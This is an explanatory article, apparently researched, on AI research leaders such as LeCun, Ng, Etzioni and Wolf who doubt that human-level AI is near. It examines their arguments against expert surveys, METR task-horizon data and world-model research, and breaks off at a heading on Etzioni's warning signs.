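# AI Research Leaders Who Doubt That Human-Level AI Is Near

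## Who are these research leaders, and what exactly do they deny?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, mostly by improving large language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further to follow instructions and reason. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of these companies have forecast AGI within years, and several have warned that it could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction.

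Some researchers who have run large AI laboratories largely reject the claim that human-level AI is near. The best known are Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Wolf. Journalists tend to quote them as a single camp, which hides how much their positions differ.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 after roughly twelve years (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026), and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on an alternative to language models. Ng started the Google Brain team, later led research at the Chinese search company Baidu, and now teaches and invests.

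Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, from its opening in 2013 until late 2022, according to the Allen School's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*. He also co-founded Vercept, a startup making AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps). Anthropic, one of the companies whose forecasts he doubts, bought Vercept, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the site where developers share about three million openly available models. *¿Quién es Thomas Wolf?* (Medina, 2026) profiles him as an expert in open-source code. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026).

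### Timing, definition and risk

AI scepticism covers three different claims. The timing claim is that human-level AI is far off. The definition claim is that "AGI" is too vaguely defined to forecast or test. The risk claim is that AI has a negligible chance of causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

| | Laboratory post | Late 2026 | Timing: far off? | Definition: "AGI" too vague? | Risk: negligible? |
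|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Head of AI research, then chief AI scientist, Facebook/Meta, 2013–2025 | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | Yes, by way of language models | Yes; prefers "human-level AI" | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Founding lead, Google Brain, 2011–2012; chief scientist, Baidu, 2014–2017 | Runs DeepLearning.AI (courses) and AI Fund (startups) | Yes, by decades | Yes | Yes |
| Oren Etzioni | Founding CEO, Allen Institute for AI, 2013–2022 | Emeritus professor, University of Washington; AI2 Incubator; Madrona (venture capital) | Yes | Not a main complaint | Yes, for the coming decades |
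| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder and chief science officer, Hugging Face, since 2016 | Still at Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying | In part: doubts that today's models can make great discoveries | Not a main complaint | Not a claim he is known for |

LeCun is listed under timing, but his claim is about a method. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a July conference that he calls language models a dead end. This implies that human-level AI is far off only if nobody finds a better method soon, and LeCun is trying to find one.

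A person can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. Etzioni's oldest argument against AI risk, for instance, does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. In a 2014 essay, excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that fearing an AI will start pursuing purposes of its own is like fearing that a calculator will start choosing its own sums. If he is right, he would still be right after someone built a human-level system.

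A person can also accept the claim about definition without accepting the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers "AGI" an overhyped term and says "powerful AI" instead. But he has said that such a system could arrive by the end of 2026, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, and he is among the executives who warn of catastrophe. He partly shares Ng's complaint about the word but neither of Ng's conclusions. Many people also fear human-level AI even though they expect it to arrive late, as the surveys below show.

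In practice the claims depend on one another. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more, and only denied that it was urgent. This position is weaker than the one with the calculator, because it no longer holds if AGI is expected sooner. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that if too little time separates Etzioni's proposed early warning signs from AGI itself, people should start worrying much sooner than he suggests.

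The definition claim is also in tension with the timing claim, because someone who thinks "AGI" means nothing cannot say it is thirty years away without first giving it a meaning. LeCun and Ng both recognize this, and each has proposed his own standard for what would count.

### What counts as AGI

The complaint about the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has considerable merit. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, which soon fell into obscurity. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in the early 2000s, when he and several colleagues wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, unlike the machine learning of the day, which could be trained for only one task at a time. A loose term was good enough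 for that purpose, but it became a problem once companies made AGI their goal and people began to predict when it would arrive.

The definitions of AGI now in use measure different things. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and reserving the name AGI for a system that at least matches the median adult on all ten. In 2025, a team that included Bengio and was led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used "a well-educated adult" as the standard and scored OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, at 57%. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". By 2023, according to press reports that Kahn cites, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion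 in profits.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how long it would take before an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that the question didn't require the company to keep its value. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

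Whether AGI had arrived by the spring of 2026 depended on the definition. By Huang's, it had. The DeepMind researchers thought that existing models fell short because their abilities were "jagged", better than most people's in mathematics but well below average at learning from experience. By the Microsoft contract's definition, AGI was further away still, since OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its revenue for the previous year was $13 billion and that it was losing money. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has himself called AGI "a very sloppy term". Forecasts are still possible, but a date is of little use until the forecaster has said what would count as AGI.

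### The forecasts they dispute

The best known of the serious forecasts with the earliest dates is "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers and then the best human AI researchers during 2027, and by about the end of that year it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Even at the time of publication, some of the scenario's authors thought somewhat later dates were more likely. The forecasts behind it extrapolate the growth of AI's coding ability and assume that AI will then speed up AI research, so the early date depends heavily on the size of that speed-up.

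Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more cautious and expects human-level AI in about 2030. Briefly reports him saying that it might take another decade. These could both be his view, with 2030 as a central guess and the decade as an outer limit. Altman has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, Fortune reported. Ng, by contrast, thinks human-level AI is decades away, and Etzioni told a conference on Seattle in 2035 that it would not arrive "even in 20 years because our rate of progress is slow", according to Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*.

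The disagreement about risk is wider. Some leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Specialists had discussed these estimates for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how they reached millions of people in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A few weeks later, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

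### Etzioni's survey of 2016

Well before ChatGPT, the two sides were already arguing about whether human-level AI being far off is a reason not to worry about it. The argument was prompted by *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of machines that outthink people. Bostrom had cited surveys of AI researchers, but Etzioni thought he could get better data.

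In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers, the AAAI, sent a one-question survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the question and the results. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

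Etzioni reported the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. The last two groups add up to 92.5%, and since he regarded anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that his survey contained no question about threats. Etzioni had asked for a date and inferred from it whether researchers were worried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. So was Bostrom, who thought that the dates in his own expert surveys came out too early. Bostrom had also asked researchers about harm. Among the hundred most cited in the field, more than half of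 those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

They compared the problem to climate change, arguing that a catastrophe more than 25 years away still matters, particularly if preparing for it may take that long. The danger they had in mind was that an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objective could produce unpredictable and irreversible results, even without malevolence. They also noted that Etzioni's numbers would support the opposite headline equally well, since 75% of the experts thought that superintelligence was coming.

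Dafoe and Russell were plainly right to reject Etzioni's inference from dates to risk, and his published response did not defend it. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, repeated that claims about risk should rest on data, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell". Dafoe and Russell did not show that the risk is large. A majority of experts gave a 15% chance of a bad outcome, which is a reason to investigate, but the experts could be mistaken.

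The survey has held up better as evidence on timing than as evidence on risk. Its first window closed in March 2026 without a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so all eighty Fellows were right not to choose it. The next window runs to March 2041. If superintelligence arrives when "AI 2027" predicts, or even a decade later, six of the eighty Fellows will have been right.

### What AI researchers thought in 2023

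A much bigger survey followed in October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible and ignore how fast it would be adopted.

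From their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call 2047 the median, but it is not the middle respondent's answer. The same procedure gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the estimate moved by one year between the first two surveys and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

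The wording of the questions moved the date at least as much. Another group of respondents, asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, again better and more cheaply than people, gave 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. It is hard to believe that the gap arose only because the questions about occupations began with particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and lacked the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

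A subtler change in the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and gave the years ("when will the chance be 50%?"), and the other half got fixed years and gave the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put even odds 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second group's put them 34 years away, in about 2057. Etzioni's 25-year "foreseeable horizon", counted from 2016, ends in 2041, so a change of phrasing can move the profession's central estimate from one side of it to the other, although the Fellows he surveyed were judging superintelligence, a higher bar.

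Doubters can cite this survey's date of 2116 and their opponents its date of 2047, but neither date deserves much trust. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents also answered three years before the models of late 2026 existed.

Their answers about harm fit Russell's attitude better than Etzioni's. About 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They gave these answers even though their profession's central estimate for the arrival of such machines was still more than two decades away.

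## Why does Yann LeCun think language models cannot reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun objects to scaling up language models as a method, and he would still object if computing power were free. Scaling means adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without changing the basic design. In a 2025 interview excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. He argues that errors pile up as a model writes, that text carries too little information about the world, and that today's systems are helpless with physical things.

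### Errors that pile up

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose that every token has the same chance *e* of sending the answer wrong, independently of the others, and that no later token can put it right. An answer of *n* tokens then comes out correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer will be right about 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, will be right about 0.004% of the time. LeCun made this argument in a May 2023 post whose title called language models "exponentially diverging and doomed".

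LeCun's arithmetic is correct but rests on faulty assumptions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and the preceding text. They cite research estimating that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the answer is right about 40% of the time, nearly ten thousand times as often as LeCun's formula predicts.

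If the share of risky tokens stays at 9% as the text grows, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 risky ones and still succeeds only about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, since even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. They concede that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

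Correcting errors makes a bigger difference. If a model catches and fixes 99% of its own errors, the per-token error rate in the example falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. An outside check helps even more. If a model gets a program right on only 37% of attempts, making ten independent attempts and keeping one that passes the tests raises its success rate to 99%, provided the tests are good. Even without an outside check, sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in an experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite.

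Formal versions of LeCun's argument must assume that a model cannot correct its earlier errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality over long outputs, but it assumes that no later token can undo an earlier error. Coding agents routinely violate this assumption when they run their tests, find the faulty line and rewrite it.

Some evidence also suggests that models register their own mistakes. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers multiplied, so errors earlier in the answer should not affect it. Yet the models in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) often got that digit wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, and did better when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation in the paper is that a model's internal state marks the text so far as wrong,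 and the model then continues with more errors. If so, the models of 2024 already had the information needed for a correction but were bad at using it.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most direct evidence on whether errors prevent AI from completing long tasks. It times human experts on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success to the time the humans needed. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

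In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the twelve-hour figure literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks.

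*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports results from a suite of much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

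These results are incompatible with a 1% chance of fatal error per token. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time makes an unrepaired fatal error about once every 144,000 tokens.

METR's data also contradict the assumption that errors are independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if each run were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed on all six runs in only about one task in 64. Its failures came mostly from tasks it could not do, and much less often from random slips along the way.

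A weaker form of the argument still holds. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing per unit of task length. If so, an agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR expects the length of tasks that agents can complete with 99% reliability to grow along a similar trend, but has not measured it because that would require many more short tasks.

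Tasks with clear success criteria also flatter the models. METR's new suite has some that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful; models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from real use inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. When the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

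So LeCun was wrong that long outputs are bound to fail. But agents do best on tasks where a check outside the model can detect their failures, and much of human work has no such check.

### What a four-year-old has seen

In a post on X in March 2024, LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model of the time was trained on. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, which makes 20 megabytes per second for two eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. The language model was trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person would need more than 100,000 years to read.

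LeCun's 2025 lectures used figures that eliminate the factor of 50. He assumed one byte per fibre per second and put a model's training text at about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, so the child and the model each take in around 10^14 bytes. He still draws the same conclusion. In Paris in July 2026 he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reports.

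Byte counts are a poor way to compare vision with text, because successive moments of vision are almost identical, while text is mostly what somebody thought worth writing down. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs regularities to find. People who are blind from birth are a harder case for him. They lack the 20-megabyte visual stream altogether and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. Touch and hearing supply some of what they miss, but their case suggests that the quantity of sensory data is not what matters most.

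The calculation is also an argument against training on text alone, but the leading laboratories now train their models on images, audio and video too. LeCun's objection to these models therefore has to be about how they learn from that material.

### Cats, teenagers and tables

For years LeCun has said that no AI system understands the physical world as well as a house cat does. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves with it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 was answering questions about such situations correctly by 2023, so either the fact was in the text or the model worked it out from other text.

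His argument is stronger when he talks about action. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training, and that there are no "fully autonomous level five self-driving cars, a task that any teenager can learn" with a few hours of practice, as Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. A level five car can drive anywhere a person could.

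That is true, but the driving example conflates what machines can do with how fast they learn it. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. The taxis stay within areas the company has prepared, and they needed millions of miles of driving to reach this level. A teenager needs perhaps 20 hours, after sixteen years of learning how objects move, and LeCun thinks this earlier learning is exactly what machines lack. He is still right about learning speed, but the gap in competence has narrowed a good deal through methods he considers inefficient.

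The evidence from robotics is also mixed. In April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it was slow and often made mistakes. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots. The company built the robot's controller around a model already trained on images and text, which is some evidence against the view that language models contribute nothing to physical skill.

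### The machine he would build instead

LeCun published his alternative in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action.

A perception module first turns what the sensors record into a summary of the present state, *s*₀. Another module, the actor, proposes a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. The world model predicts where each would lead, so that *s*₁ follows from *s*₀ and *a*₀, *s*₂ from *s*₁ and *a*₁, and so on to the end of the plan. A cost function then gives each predicted state a number, which is low if the state is good. Part of this function is fixed by the designers, and part is a learned estimate of costs further ahead. The system adjusts the actions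 until the total

*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*_T)

is as low as it can make it, carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again. A language model in its basic form picks the next token without any such search. (LeCun also thinks that the cost function would make these systems controllable, which safety researchers dispute.)

Learning to predict video is difficult because a model that had to forecast every pixel of a street scene would waste most of its capacity on details nobody could predict, such as leaves and reflections. LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then estimates the second embedding from the first, and training reduces the distance between the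 estimate and the actual embedding. Because JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details.

Both encoders could also give the same output for every video, in which case the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA aims to prevent it, for example by penalising embeddings that vary too little between inputs.

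### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

The best-known test of the idea on robots comes from LeCun's time at Meta. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. The researchers then trained a predictor on fewer than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to forecast how an arm's movements would change the scene. They installed the system on arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data.

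For each task, the robot received a picture of the goal. It predicted the embedding that each of many possible movements would lead to, made the movement whose predicted embedding was closest to that of the goal picture, and repeated the process. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Choosing a movement took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes using a video-generating model from Nvidia. This difference supports LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful.

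The result is real, but the problem is small. The researchers made only ten attempts per task in each laboratory. For picking and placing, they also supplied intermediate pictures, such as the hand already gripping the cup, so people had already broken the job into steps. A 10-year-old can do that part of the planning without being shown any pictures. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes to have the machine do it with a stack of JEPAs working at different time scales.

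AMI Labs has produced little that outsiders can test. *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, a report by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists theoretical papers from the spring of 2026, without downloadable models or demonstrations, and an exclusive partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company. LeCun told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial applications in 2027. The report, whose author admits to believing in language models, gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

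The published research is mixed as well. Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the kind of target that JEPA is trained to predict, but also found that existing models of this type are brittle, according to Tech Times. On October 29, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which a small model, given the right data, formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. LeCun's theory predicts this better internal picture, but it has yet to lead to machines that can do more.

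AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, has called world models complementary to language models, a milder position than LeCun's view that language models are a "dead end". *V-JEPA 2* is consistent with LeBrun's position, because the researchers connected their model to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun also objects to the term "artificial general intelligence", which he called a misnomer in Paris in February 2025 because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December he called the idea of general intelligence itself nonsense. He argues that people think their own intelligence is general because they cannot conceive of most of the problems they are unable to solve.

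Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of today's large AI models. He added that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747.

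LeCun answered by comparing the number of ways to sort visual inputs into "yes" and "no" with the number that brains can carry out. He treated the optic nerve's signal at one moment as a million bits, each on or off, which gives 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible inputs. Describing every connection in a brain takes about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these sortings, a vanishingly small share. He was not impressed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle compute anything, because for most problems this would be hopelessly slow.

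Both men are right about what they are describing, and LeCun said that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. Nearly all of the sortings he counts are random patterns that nobody would ever want to compute. His point is a good argument for the term "human-level AI", but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI is far away, since a specialised ability ought to be easier to match than a universal one.

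### His forecasts from 2022 to 2026

LeCun's 2022 paper gave no date for human-level AI. In February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, he wrote that language models were an "off-ramp" on the highway towards it. That December he told CNBC that cat-level or dog-level AI would come years before human-level AI. On Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said human-level systems would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

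Later that year LeCun sounded more hopeful. He told the investor Nikhil Kamath that human-level AI was possible within five to ten years if everything went well, though it would probably take longer. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the existing type of language model as the core of AI systems within three to five years.

He was more cautious again in April 2026. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. This puts human-level AI after the spring of 2031. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also quotes his reason, that AI has turned out harder than expected for 70 years. His earliest plausible date has moved back and forth between about 2029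 and 2034, with no clear trend, while other forecasters have brought theirs sharply forward.

His account of what language models can do has changed more. In Seoul he said that, apart from mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said these fields are exceptions because code and mathematics are predictable sequences, which suit a machine that predicts the next token. That explanation is hard to accept now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A better explanation is that a computer can test a program or verify a proof, so a model can practise on millions of them and learn from its failures.

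The exception for software also matters for LeCun's view of when human-level AI will arrive. "AI 2027" requires language models to write code and run experiments well enough to speed up AI research, but not to understand tables or drive cars. That research could include work on world models, so even if language models are a dead end, as LeCun says, they could still help their replacement arrive sooner. Much depends on whether they get better at judging which experiments are worth running, a kind of judgement METR still finds them weak at.

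## What would count as human-level AI for Ng, Etzioni and Wolf, and how much of it has happened?

Andrew Ng would measure AI against a remote worker, whereas LeCun measures it against cats and children. Oren Etzioni has listed warning signs that human-level AI is approaching, and Thomas Wolf looks for an AI that asks a question nobody has thought to ask. These standards are specific enough to compare with what AI systems could do by late 2026.

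### Ng's definition and his "many decades"

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. In a February 2026 interview, he said AI was closer to this than before but still "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

He blames much earlier dates on companies that lower the bar. When a business talks of reaching AGI within a few quarters, Ng writes in his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), it usually has a much easier definition in mind. He worries about people who take such talk literally, such as high-school students who avoid certain subjects because they expect AGI to make them pointless. (He has a similar complaint about extinction warnings, which he thinks the industry stokes for publicity and to shape regulation,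 as Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.)

The charge fits Jensen Huang, who was content with an AI that could briefly build a $1 billion business, but not Dario Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have every interface that a person working remotely has, spend days or weeks on a task without help, and run as millions of copies. That is more than Ng asks for, except that the system has no body. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but allowed that it might take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it might be only one to two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported.

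Ng and Amodei disagree about how fast AI is improving, so they would still predict different dates even if they shared a definition of human-level AI. If companies do use an easier definition, people should distrust the companies' dates, but that doesn't mean human-level AI is decades away.

### The Turing-AGI Test

In his letter, Ng also proposes a way to judge whether AI has reached human level. Alan Turing's 1950 test measures whether a computer can pass for a person in a text conversation. Ng considers this a poor measure of intelligence because contestants for the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's idea, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He also distrusts fixed benchmarks because developers end up tuning their models to the published questions, at least indirectly.

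In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

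Passing this test is easier than meeting Ng's definition, because a test held over Zoom can't include physical tasks such as learning to drive a truck. The test also leaves a lot to the judge. Ng does not say how many jobs an AI must do, so one that could answer phones but not keep accounts would pass with one judge and fail with another. If the AI must match a specialist at any job a judge might pick, it needs more breadth than any single person has.

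OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how well the company's agents do one real job, OpenAI's own research. It estimates how often they finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied even more with the kind of work than with its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

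Ng's test lasts for days, and an employee who finished fewer than half of a morning's assignments would not seem skilled. OpenAI counts a task only if no person intervenes, which is stricter than Ng's test, where the subject gets feedback. But OpenAI's count is probably more lenient in another way, because researchers have little reason to assign work they expect an agent to do badly. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling since March may not be entirely a gain in ability.

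The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. But the company also says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Both statements are consistent with agents that are extremely useful but still need supervision. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which was closer to Ng's design, and no model met the standard for an employee.

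Ng is therefore right that AI does not yet meet his standard, but "many decades" is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and even if half of that gain came from changes in what researchers assigned, the rest would still be fast progress. One of his two examples has arguably happened already in mathematics, where AI systems have settled problems that would more than earn a doctorate. His estimate is most plausible for the other, learning to drive as quickly as a person does, because that requires closing the same gap in physical learning that LeCun wants to close with world models.

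### Etzioni's canaries

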